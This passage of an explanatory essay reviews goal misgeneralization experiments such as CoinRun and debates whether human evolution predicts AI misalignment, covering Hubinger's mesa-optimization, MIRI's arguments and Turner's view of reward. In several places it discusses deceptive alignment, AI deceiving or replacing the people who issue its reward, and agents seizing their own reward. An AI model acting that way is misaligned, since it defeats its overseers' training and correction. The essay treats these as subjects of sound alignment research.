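The 2010 paper has a more extreme case. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a 3 by 3 grid of dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. The bird sees the worm only when standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats.

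This agent builds a model of its world from experience and plans with it at every step. The model wrongly assumes that the agent's current observation contains everything relevant, so it predicts food where the agent has found food before, even at the corridor end where the agent has just eaten. The new worm can't be there. The researchers searched over combinations of a reward for eating and a reward for novelty, which the agent received for actions it had not recently taken from the same square.

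| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its whole life and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The best reward put most of its weight on novelty, and agents given that reward ate more than 370 times as many worms as those rewarded only for eating.

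Singh and colleagues explain these results by the agents' limitations. A short life leaves too little time to learn, and a crude model gives bad predictions. An agent with enough time, a stable world and a learning method certain to converge on the best behaviour would do just as well with a simple fitness-based reward. They also cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best if its goal were to "maximize the expected number of your descendants". On their account, animals evolved to value food and sex for their own sake only because they lack that understanding.

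Reinforcement learning has hints called shaping rewards, which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, and their influence fades as the agent learns. One could object that a reward for water or novelty is only a hint of this kind, but the novelty reward is different because the bird has to keep exploring until the end of its life. In another experiment, which appears in both papers, agents lived in a world with two boxes that held no food for the first half of their lives. The best reward still favoured opening boxes, so the agents were already good at it when the food appeared. A shaping reward might have faded before then.

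Larger systems have used the same arrangement. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that DeepMind trained in 2018 to play a capture-the-flag video game. Within each match, the agents learned from points for flags and attacks. Between matches, a second process compared 30 agents by their wins, replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones, and adjusted their internal rewards. A win or loss is a single piece of information about thousands of actions, so learning from it alone would have been extremely slow.

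For AI developers, this means that a training signal can differ from what they want without being a mistake. But the researchers could calculate fitness exactly and choose each reward by testing it in the kinds of world where the agents would live, which developers usually can't do. Singh and colleagues still think people who write rewards by hand should reward the result they want, not a way of achieving it. A reward that fits one world can also fail in another. If someone changed the hungry-thirsty grid so that thirsty agents could eat, an agent with the winning reward would still be rewarded for drinking and would probably waste steps on trips to the water.

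### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how trained agents perform on levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles that kill it on contact to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated game levels, always with a coin at the right-hand end. In these levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward. To test which of the two the agents had learned, the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dealt with obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of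 the level.

The researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal. If the agent got stuck or ran into an enemy, that would be a failure of capability. They also distinguish goal misgeneralization from a badly specified reward, where the agent scores highly on the reward but behaves in ways its designers didn't intend. An agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

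Next, the researchers varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. When it did so in only 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often in the test, and higher percentages helped further. Random placement helped less in a similar experiment with a mouse in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and made the region larger and larger. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location had become an unreliable guide.

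The CoinRun agents had two learned parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level, and having a coin in view made no noticeable difference to it. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. An actor that followed the critic's estimates would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it. The actor had learned something like "go right" and the critic something like "be at the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin". Byrnes's definition of inner alignment concerns estimates like the critic's, but in this test they didn't determine what the agent did.

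It is debatable whether "go right" counts as a goal or only a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is reacting in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. In a small grid world, the test assigned a probability of 0.9999 to goal pursuit for paths that led to the wrong place, and 0.07 for paths that imitated a loss of skill. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, so for CoinRun the evidence of a goal is the behaviour itself.

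### Later work on misgeneralized goals

CoinRun was one of the first demonstrations of its kind, and used small networks that each took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning, with examples including a language model that asked a needless question before answering. Under the paper's definition, the system must be able to do the intended task in the new situation, but it need not represent a goal internally.

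In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had learned to follow a bot that knew the order. They then replaced the bot with one that always used a wrong order. The agent followed it and collected more and more negative reward, although it could observe its past reward. In another example, an agent collected apples for reward and picked up shields for protection against monsters. An agent trained on lives of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields in longer lives after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on lives of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, switched to apples.

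*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, shows that the share of coins collected can be a misleading measure of success. An agent given the standard training got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may owe its small lead to avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The paper also introduces a method that lets the agent keep learning in the new levels without reward information there. An agent trained this way went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

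Despite the result with 2 per cent of levels, a few varied examples aren't always enough, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the wrong goal there can lose a substantial amount of the true reward. Suppose that the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1 and that 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal does perfectly in the other 99 per cent and loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible score. If training accepts any agent within 0.02 of the best score, it can accept this one. Now suppose that after deployment 90 per cent of levels are distinguishing and the agent loses more than 0.8 in each. Its average is then more than 0.72 below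 the best. The safe share of varied levels therefore depends on how close to perfect the training gets.

Their alternative is to let an adversary choose the training levels with the highest *regret*, which is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. If a mouse runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary picks levels with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible also does well on any other mix of levels from the same set. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always prevent it. The proof assumes that the designers can train in distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. It therefore assumes there is no specification gap, and a training signal that is wrong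 in rare situations would break the guarantee.

### Water and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran another experiment that more closely resembles the hungry-thirsty world. An agent received reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

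Water and keys play the same role, since each is needed for the next step but neither counts as success. The search built water into the reward, while the agent learned to pursue keys from a reward given only for chests.

| Experiment | What counted as success | What the reward paid for | What the agent pursued | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry-thirsty | Eating | Eating and avoiding thirst | Water and food | Specification |
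| Foraging | Eating worms | Mostly novelty, some eating | New places and worms | Specification |
| CoinRun, coin moved | Getting the coin | Getting the coin | The right-hand end | Reward |
| Keys and chests, many keys | Opening chests | Opening chests | Keys, then chests | Reward |

The remedies differ too. In the hungry-thirsty and foraging worlds, making the reward match fitness would make the agents less successful. The reward in CoinRun already matched what the designers wanted, so the researchers improved the agents' behaviour by changing the levels.

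Both gaps produce an agent that pursues something other than success, so they are easy to confuse. Langosco and colleagues explain their result with a human example: people care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. They credit an earlier version of this comparison with evolution to Singh and colleagues. Like the taste for sweet food, the example fits only the first mapping. If brain reward is the training signal, a taste for rich food is more like the value of water in the hungry-thirsty world, and the human counterpart of the CoinRun agent is someone who passes up reward they could have had.

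## The argument from genetic fitness, from 2019 to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The CoinRun agents were small, and their failure to get the coin did no harm. Writers who worry about the same kind of failure in far more capable AI usually turn to humans for evidence. Their argument starts from the fitness gap. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced people who make plans and rarely plan to spread their genes. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers drew several conclusions about AI from these facts, and most of the later ones are stronger than the first.

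### The 2019 version

In a 2007 essay, now on the site Read the Sequences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined people who deliberately pursue genetic fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce. They would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and would give up sweets once these reduced their chances of reproducing. Women past the menopause would look after their grandchildren until illness made them a net burden on the family, and would then kill themselves. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection did not produce such people because they are hard to build. Even evolutionary biologists need long chains of abstract reasoning to connect a trait with reproductive success.

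Hubinger and colleagues made the comparison part of a general account of machine learning. They distinguish what training has optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap was designed to keep water in, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. In their account, most organisms are like this, and a plant only follows rules that selection has favoured. Humans also search through possible plans, which lets them do things no ancestor did, such as building computers.

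A training algorithm that happens to produce such a planner scores only what the planner does. In slightly simplified notation:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[*B*(π(θ))],  where π(θ) = argmax over π of E[*M*(π, θ)]

Here θ is the system's parameters and π is its policy, or how it behaves. *B* is the base objective, which training uses to score the system, and *M* is the mesa-objective, which the system uses to choose its behaviour. Training picks the parameters θ* whose behaviour scores best on *B*. *M* affects the score only through behaviour, so any *M* that leads to the same behaviour in training gets the same score.

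Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a button and a lamp. In training, pressing the button always lights the lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it. The reward depends only on the lamp. A system that wants light and a system that wants button presses both press the button as often as they can, so training cannot favour one over the other. A system could infer from the timing that the lamp determines the reward, but it would earn no extra reward for doing so.

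They call a system *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose objective is to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust, but if it finds an easier one, such as the soil in a potted plant, it vacuums that up instead.

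Such substitute goals, or proxies, also save computation. To see a reason to avoid stubbing her toe, a child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that the injury slightly reduces her chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training in complex environments may favour proxies for the same reason, provided the proxy's link to the base objective stays fairly stable.

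They also point out that humans are a special case in one respect. Early humans could not observe DNA or the effect of their actions on their fitness, so to pursue fitness they would have needed DNA that encoded a model of genes and of everything that helps genes spread. An inborn liking for food takes much less encoding because it refers to things the senses detect. Selection also shapes the brain only through DNA, which they call an *information funnel*, whereas deep learning sets each of a network's parameters directly. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each worth two bits, and an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so there is roughly one bit for every 17,000 connections.

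This caveat weakens the comparison with today's language models, which have read a great deal about what people want before their developers start rewarding them. But it removes only one reason to expect a mismatch. The lamp problem doesn't depend on ignorance, and a system may understand an objective without adopting it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this possibility as *deceptive alignment*, in which a system learns what the training signal rewards and scores well on it to pursue some other goal.

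They therefore conclude cautiously that if training produces a system that plans, its objective may differ from the training signal, and the difference may appear only in situations outside training. They also think it might be possible to avoid producing planners at all.

### Points 15 and 16 of *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's own later version has fewer qualifications. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which he published in 2022, is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In points 15 and 16 he argues from human evolution.

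In point 16, Yudkowsky argues that even hard training on an exact loss function will not produce an AI that goes on pursuing that function in new situations. His evidence is that selection optimized for fitness, which he treats as an exact and simple loss function, yet humans do not explicitly pursue it. He says that this is what happened "in the only case we know about". He also argues on theoretical grounds that the first good solutions a realistic search finds will not be systems that pursue the objective itself.

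Yudkowsky is arguing most directly against the idea that enough training on the right loss guarantees "perfect inner alignment". One counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, so that argument succeeds. But his wording, that outer optimization "doesn't produce inner optimization in that direction", is a claim about training in general. That claim relies heavily on the theoretical premise, which he doesn't defend at any length in the list.

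In point 15, Yudkowsky argues that a sharp gain in an AI's abilities may break many safety properties at once, as he thinks happened with humans and genetic fitness. By his reckoning, modern humans developed rapidly for about 50,000 years, and farming, which arrived some 40,000 years in, did not break the link between human behaviour and fitness. Contraception and many other technologies came much later and in one burst, when people had also begun to reflect more on themselves and to learn more from their culture. Many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness then failed at about the same time.

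The burst was fast compared with natural selection, which needs many generations to respond. Contraception spread over decades, so a human institution that wanted to respond would have had time. The lesson applies to AI only if an AI's abilities grow faster than its developers can notice problems and retrain it. That may happen, but human history isn't evidence that it will, because selection was so slow.

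### Capabilities that outrun values

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a related argument in the same year in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which some AI's abilities suddenly generalize to fields far beyond its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but its good behaviour does not.

Human ancestors could not reason about genetic fitness, but they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and both habits served their fitness. Modern humans can reason about fitness, yet they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food. Soares thinks an AI that behaves well before its abilities increase sharply is like those ancestors, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it will do later.

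Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry in points 21 and 22 of the MIRI list. A person with a false belief makes wrong predictions and can see the error, so reality pushes every learner towards the same true beliefs. A value can fit every test during training and differ from the loss function elsewhere without any observation contradicting it, so learners aren't pushed towards one set of values in the same way. He concludes that abilities generalize further than alignment does.

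The missing step between selection and human values matters here. Brain reward corrects a person's values throughout life, although nothing corrects them towards fitness. A boy who expects to love oysters may try one and change his mind. Selection has no such influence on individuals. If developers keep training an AI, their signal acts on it more like brain reward than like selection. The sharp left turn therefore needs a further assumption, such as that training has stopped, that the signal is wrong in the new situations, or that the AI can now evade correction. MIRI's researchers argue for assumptions like these. In point 18 of the list, for example, Yudkowsky warns that a capable system could earn reward by deceiving or replacing the people who issue it.

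### The book and its online supplement

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general audience in 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers (2025), the book's main claim is that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if they build it. The comparison with evolution is in the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host pointed out to Soares that chatbots seem mostly to be trying to help and asked why that shouldn't give people hope. Soares replied with the book's comparison to human evolution.

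In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what aliens would have predicted about human tastes if they had known only how selection shaped them. A sensible guess would be bear fat covered in honey and sprinkled with salt, since it is rich in things human ancestors needed. People eat ice cream instead, and some drinks contain sweeteners with no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to argue that knowing how developers trained an AI doesn't reveal what it will want.

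The chapter also compares gradient descent with natural selection, as *Resources for Chapter 4* notes. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm in machine learning, repeatedly adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that improves the training signal.

*A lot of people want kids*, a page of the online supplement, answers the objection that many people want children, so perhaps humans care about fitness to some extent and an AI would care about people to some extent. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people care about children, family, sex, fame and power, which are only proxies for fitness. Sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, although a donor who wanted to maximize fitness would gladly pay to donate. Most tyrants have had the power to father thousands of children and haven't tried.

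They then imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, preventing every illness and lengthening the child's healthy life without changing the child's personality. They expect almost all parents would eventually choose it. They argue that an AI that cared about friendliness the way humans care about fitness would invent the equivalent of birth control and children without DNA, and would pursue "only a pointless shadow of what any human would wish or intend". Even if a few AIs did care about people slightly, they add, the AIs might keep a small preserve for humans and use nearly everything else for something worthless.

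The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that selection acts on heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them. If selection counted copies of the molecule, animals could easily gain fitness by storing extra copies of their DNA in every cell, and they generally don't. If the treated children can still pass their parents' traits to their own children, the parents have lost no fitness. The treatment reduces the parents' fitness only if it prevents those traits from being inherited, and parents might feel quite differently about a treatment that did. The facts about sperm banks and tyrants don't depend on the thought experiment, and they are better evidence that few people try to maximize fitness.

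Yudkowsky also changes what he compares with fitness. In *AGI Ruin* it is the loss function, but in the supplement it is friendliness, a trait people want in an AI. The phrase "what you train for", like "outer objective", can refer to either.

| Version | What corresponds to fitness | Conclusion about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | The base objective | A trained planner may pursue something other than its training signal |
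| MIRI, point 16, 2022 | An exact loss function | Training on it will not produce a system that pursues it |
| Soares, 2022 | Behaviour that looked good before abilities took off | That behaviour will not survive the change |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, supplement, 2025 | Friendliness towards people | An AI will pursue a distorted substitute |

### The ice cream exchange

Yudkowsky had already used ice cream as an example in an interview on the podcast Bankless in early 2023. He said that no food in the ancestral environment had so much sugar, salt and fat together, and that humans evolved to want strawberries, honey and freshly cooked gazelle, but ice cream suited their taste buds better than any of these. He offered this as a case of optimizing for one thing on the outside and getting another on the inside.

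Quintin Pope, a researcher who studies how human values form, replied the next month. In his account, genes build circuits that give a high reward for foods like ice cream. When someone eats ice cream, these circuits respond, and the person becomes more likely to seek it out again. Pope argues that nothing has generalized badly, because the preference is exactly what the reward should be expected to produce. He draws a modest lesson for developers, which is to avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He grants that this can be difficult, since many modern systems learn from reward functions that are themselves learned, and nobody knows the details of those functions.

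Pope also objects to treating the savannah as training and the modern world as the test. People today learn to eat from scratch among modern foods, not on the savannah. A test of generalization would put one trained learner in a new environment, but this comparison is between different learners who grew up in different environments.

One defender of Yudkowsky answered that the advice amounts to "use the true reward function". Suppose selection favours a taste for nourishing food, but the circuits reward sweetness and fat. On the savannah the two rules pick out nearly the same foods, so no ancestor's experience could show that the circuits encoded the wrong rule. Once ice cream exists, reinforcement learning easily explains why people like it, but developers need to see such an error before it happens, and the defender doubted that they could with present methods. Another commenter added that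 an AI deployed in the world will meet situations its developers didn't choose. The developers will have designed the mechanism that issues reward without approving each reward, much as selection did.

The first defender conceded that an agent doing what it is rewarded for is not showing an inner alignment failure, but probably an outer one. Pope maintained that developers have an advantage over natural selection because they can choose the training data and decide which actions to reward.

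By then the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Ice cream is an example of a specification gap. On the scale used for heroin and diet drinks, a bowl of ice cream for a well-fed person might score −1 for fitness, +5 for reward and +5 for preference, which gives a specification gap of +6, a reward gap of 0 and a fitness gap of +6. Like contraception, it illustrates a badly chosen signal, not a learner that wants something other than its signal. Pope's remedy doesn't remove the danger of choosing a signal that fits only familiar conditions.

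Another commenter described a case that would be a reward gap. A child who has eaten ice cream might conclude that licking cold things is pleasant and put her tongue on a metal pole in winter. The ice cream was rewarding because it was sweet and creamy, but the child learned the wrong lesson, as the CoinRun agents did.

Soares has pointed out that people like ice cream frozen but not melted, although melting removes no calories. He takes this to show that training leads to preferences for correlates of the signal in odd and specific ways. This preference is odd from the standpoint of fitness, but the mouth also senses cold and texture, and brain reward can respond to both. An alien who could read the reward circuits and had a carton of ice cream would probably predict the preference, whereas the alien who guesses bear fat knows only what selection favoured. Developers know the reward rule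 when they wrote it by hand, but they are closer to the alien who guesses bear fat when another neural network supplies the reward.

### As an existence proof

The weakest version of the argument from genetic fitness is that optimizing for something need not produce a system that pursues it. Three facts are enough to show this: selection favoured fitness, it produced beings that pursue goals, and hardly any of them pursue fitness. How selection produced these beings doesn't matter, so the argument doesn't depend on brain reward. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this weakest version.

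The proof no longer depends on humans, since the CoinRun agents failed in the same way under an ordinary machine learning algorithm and with a correct reward. The human case can add an example of a learner that understands the objective. Many biologists can define inclusive fitness and still stop at two children, which is evidence that learning what one was selected for doesn't make one want it.

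The human case, however, is evidence only about learning the objective late. William Hamilton defined inclusive fitness in 1964, two or three generations ago, so selection has had almost no time to favour people who adopt it as a goal. Pope makes the related point that nobody on the savannah had the concept, so selection had no chance to attach a reward to it. A language model may understand what its developers want before they begin to reward it, and human evolution contains no comparable case.

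Pope thinks that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximizing that objective. For example, the human visual system predicts what a person is about to see, but people don't sit in dark rooms to make the predictions easier. He argues that language models likewise predict text without wanting to predict it well. He therefore accepts something like the conclusion of point 16 but denies that it is alarming, because a system that doesn't pursue its training signal may still have values its developers like. Yudkowsky believes that such values are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Human evolution can't show how small that fraction is, because there were no developers whose preferences could be compared with the values humans ended up with.

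### As a forecast

The stronger reading is that gradient descent *will* produce AI that pursues something else. Yudkowsky relies on humans as the only known case of an optimization process producing general intelligence. People who would compare AI training to a human childhood instead of to evolution count childhood as another case.

A simple calculation shows how much one case can support. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no other knowledge, puts the probability of another failure at

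(failures + 1) / (cases + 2) = (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3

That is a serious risk, but far from certainty, and the estimate treats gradient descent as another trial of the same kind as natural selection. If selection failed for reasons that don't apply to gradient descent, the figure should be closer to what a forecaster would have said without the human case. Theory can push the figure up again, but the increase would then rest on the theory rather than the human case.

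Yudkowsky expected this reply. In point 15 of the MIRI list, he mentions the objection that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck, and warns against using it to dismiss the one case where the phenomenon occurred. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist Doomimir grants to an optimist that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but says the differences don't affect the lessons he draws.

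Only some of the lessons from evolution carry over to AI training. The button-and-lamp problem applies to both processes, because both favour systems by their behaviour. The danger of a sudden change in conditions also applies to both. The inability of early humans to represent fitness has no clear equivalent in a language model, and neither does the information funnel, because training adjusts a network's parameters directly. Yudkowsky argued on the podcast that the funnel might have helped selection by forcing it to find simpler solutions, so that gradient descent would produce something stranger. Pope answered that gradient descent also has a strong bias towards simple solutions, and that the two processes are not comparable anyway, since selection tunes a learning process and gradient descent tunes the learned system. Neither argument gives a reliable estimate of how often training will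 go wrong.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the forecast to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people. That fact is a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known, but any direct evidence about the war should outweigh it. Researchers can now get direct evidence about AI by training systems and testing how they behave in new situations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky, because his forecast concerns systems more capable than any that researchers could test when he wrote, and he doubts that tests on weaker systems will reveal their problems. But evolution is also a weaker and different process, so the same doubt applies to evidence from it.

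*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that AI training resembles selective breeding more closely than natural selection. A breeder has a purpose, inspects the animals and chooses which to mate, as developers choose what to reward. This analogy makes the forecast less bleak, since breeders have produced animals that reliably herd sheep. But a breeder who wants healthy dogs, judges them by looks and selects for a flat face may get dogs that struggle to breathe. Developers who reward answers that merely look right run a similar risk.

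One commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* would keep the conclusion but drop most of the analogy. Many different systems can achieve the same low loss, so we can't tell from the loss alone how a system achieves it or what it will do in other situations. Evolution then becomes one example among several. This is a better basis for the argument, but it supports uncertainty about what a system will do until someone examines it, rather than a prediction that it will go wrong.

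### Leaving out brain reward

Selection and gradient descent reach behaviour by different routes:

| Process | Route |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes → reward circuits → values, through a lifetime's experience → behaviour → fitness |
| Gradient descent | Parameters → behaviour → training signal |

The 2019 formula leaves out the reward circuits and the lifetime of learning. It treats the brain as a finished planner that selection chose for its behaviour. *A lot of people want kids* likewise goes directly from selection to what people care about, and calls the results proxies without mentioning the reward that helped form them. The bear fat example does refer to taste, but a taste for sweetness can mean either the inborn response to sugar, which selection shaped, or an adult's fondness for a particular pudding, which comes from eating puddings.

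The omission may partly reflect a different theory of the brain. Replying to CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Byrnes placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to evolutionary psychologists such as Pinker, who give less weight to learning within a lifetime. On that view, an account that goes straight from natural selection to human preferences leaves out much less.

Even if Byrnes's theory is right, the existence proof still holds despite the omission, and so does the supplement's general worry that an AI may not do what people want. That worry is about the whole gap between what people intend and what the AI values, which corresponds to the fitness gap under the second mapping. It applies however much of the gap comes from the reward and however much from the learning. But the split does affect how likely the AI is to go against what people want, because developers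 can do things that selection could not, such as correcting a reward after seeing what it produces.

The missing step matters most for point 16, where Yudkowsky claims that an AI will fail to pursue its loss function *even if* the loss is exact. Fitness corresponds to that loss only under the first mapping, where selection is the training algorithm. Under the second mapping, the loss corresponds to brain reward, and people who eat ice cream or use contraception have learned faithfully from a signal that tracks fitness inexactly. To support point 16 under this mapping, Yudkowsky would need examples of people who turn down something their own brains would have rewarded more.

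## "Reward is not the optimization target" and people who refuse to wirehead

Alex Turner's best-known essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), relies on the kind of people missing from point 16. He points out that people learn from brain reward but usually don't wirehead, and he expects AI systems trained by reinforcement learning to behave similarly. He was arguing against the view that a capable system trained on reward will want reward, which he had held during his PhD on reinforcement learning theory.

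Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his example, it would choose receiving the reward of a pizza without eating one over eating a pizza without receiving any reward. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without having a concept of reward or making plans. A reward optimizer has almost no reward gap, even when reward no longer comes from its usual sources.

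### What reward does to a learner

Suppose someone goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers brain reward, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, which is called credit assignment. Turner's examples of these thoughts include: it will be fun to see friends, the pizza shop is nearby, it is time to take out a wallet. None of them is about reward, so the person becomes more likely to go out for pizza again but no more likely to think about reward. If the person had walked in thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the brain would have strengthened that thought too, and Turner accepts that people can come to want reward for itself in this way.

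The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, works in much the same way. After each action, the algorithm changes the agent's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · *R* · ∇θ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, the gradient ∇θ log π points in the direction that raises this probability fastest, *R* is the reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. Reward only scales the change. If an agent with a single parameter chooses between two actions with equal probability and α = 1, a reward of 1 raises the probability of the action it took from 50 to about 62 per cent in one update, while a reward of 0 changes nothing. If the agent never presses a certain button, the updates are the same whether the reward for pressing it would have been 1 or a million.

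Turner therefore suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because he sees reward as something that changes the learner, not as a signal of which outcomes are good. In November 2022 he corrected one detail, his original claim that reward in these methods strengthens the computations that came before it. He now says only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This weakens the pizza story a little, because the formula refers to actions, not thoughts. Which thoughts grow stronger along with an action depends on what the network already contains.

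Some algorithms provably converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the situations that lead to it. Turner imagines a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Suppose that the drug gives a reward of 1,000 and lies 200 steps away, that staying at home gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and that the discount factor is 0.99 per step. The discounted value of staying at home is then 100 and that of the drug is about 134, so once the drug's value has spread back far enough, the agent sets off. A learner that has to find these values by experience gets the same guarantee only if it keeps trying every action. Turner argues that the guarantee doesn't apply to real agents, because any that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

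"Maximizing reward" can also describe either the training or the trained agent. At a workshop, Turner challenged the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio over a slide about maximizing reward. One reader suggested that they had misunderstood each other, since Bengio might have meant only that training searches for the policy with the highest reward. Turner disagreed because Bengio's next slide cited work predicting that advanced agents will interfere with their own reward. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, thinks its basic point is that it isn't true by definition that trained agents want reward. He agrees with that point but thinks several forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

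### Why the trash collector leaves the button alone

Turner imagines a trainer who presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. Eventually the AI learns what the button does, but Turner gives two reasons why it wouldn't press the button itself. First, training has strengthened whatever makes the AI recognize trash and carry it to the can, and nothing that aims at the button. Second, even if the AI considers pressing the button, it can predict that doing so would make it more inclined to press again, and that it would then stop collecting trash. If it cares about collecting trash, it will leave the button alone. Turner thinks this is usually why people don't wirehead. They have come to care about things such as their dogs, and wireheading would make them stop caring.

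This second reason requires an agent that can foresee how it would change. For agents that can't yet do this, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach, as parents should keep cocaine out of a crib. Foresight doesn't always protect people. The woman with an electrode in her thalamus asked her family to keep the device from her but soon demanded it back.

Michael Cohen, whose work Bengio had cited, reaches the opposite conclusion about AI. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), he argues from six assumptions that a sufficiently advanced agent, planning over the long term in an unknown environment, would cause everyone to die. The argument comes from the paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. A commenter on Cohen's essay replied with the example of a monk who can work out that narcotics would be more rewarding than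 any meditation he has experienced. The monk refuses them because he knows they would draw him away from goals such as seeing other people smile.

The monk is imaginary, so he isn't evidence about how often people refuse. But the example shows that Cohen's conclusion requires an agent whose plans aim at reward. The monk can predict a large reward and doesn't seize it, because his plans don't aim at reward.

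### Selection on reward and selection on fitness

Turner also answers the objection that, however any single agent learns, training keeps whatever earns high reward and so must end with agents that want reward. He replies that the same reasoning gives the wrong answer for evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) but "did not get IGF optimizers".

This reply treats natural selection as the training process, but in the pizza example the training process is learning within a lifetime. A commenter on the essay asked why genetic fitness had come up at all, when the subject was learning within a lifetime.

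The change does not weaken the argument as Turner states it. He is attacking the rule that, for any X, selecting agents on X produces an agent that optimizes X. One counterexample refutes this rule because it covers every X and every kind of selection. Turner claims only that the rule is false, and adds that the selection argument would be too weak on its own even if reinforcement learning produced reward optimizers.

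The refutation doesn't show how often training on reward produces reward-seekers. Genetic fitness is a poor guide to how often this happens, because a person's own fitness never updates them, whereas brain reward and training signals constantly change the learner.

Turner returned to the subject in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), where one reader did use the fitness example to make a forecast. The reader thought nobody really expects an AI to care about literal reward, for the same reason that nobody expects evolution to make people spend their days copying their DNA in test tubes. Another commenter replied that many people would probably try wireheading if it worked reliably, since people get addicted to drugs. This reply correctly compares an AI's reward with brain reward, although most people who try a drug don't become dependent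 on it.

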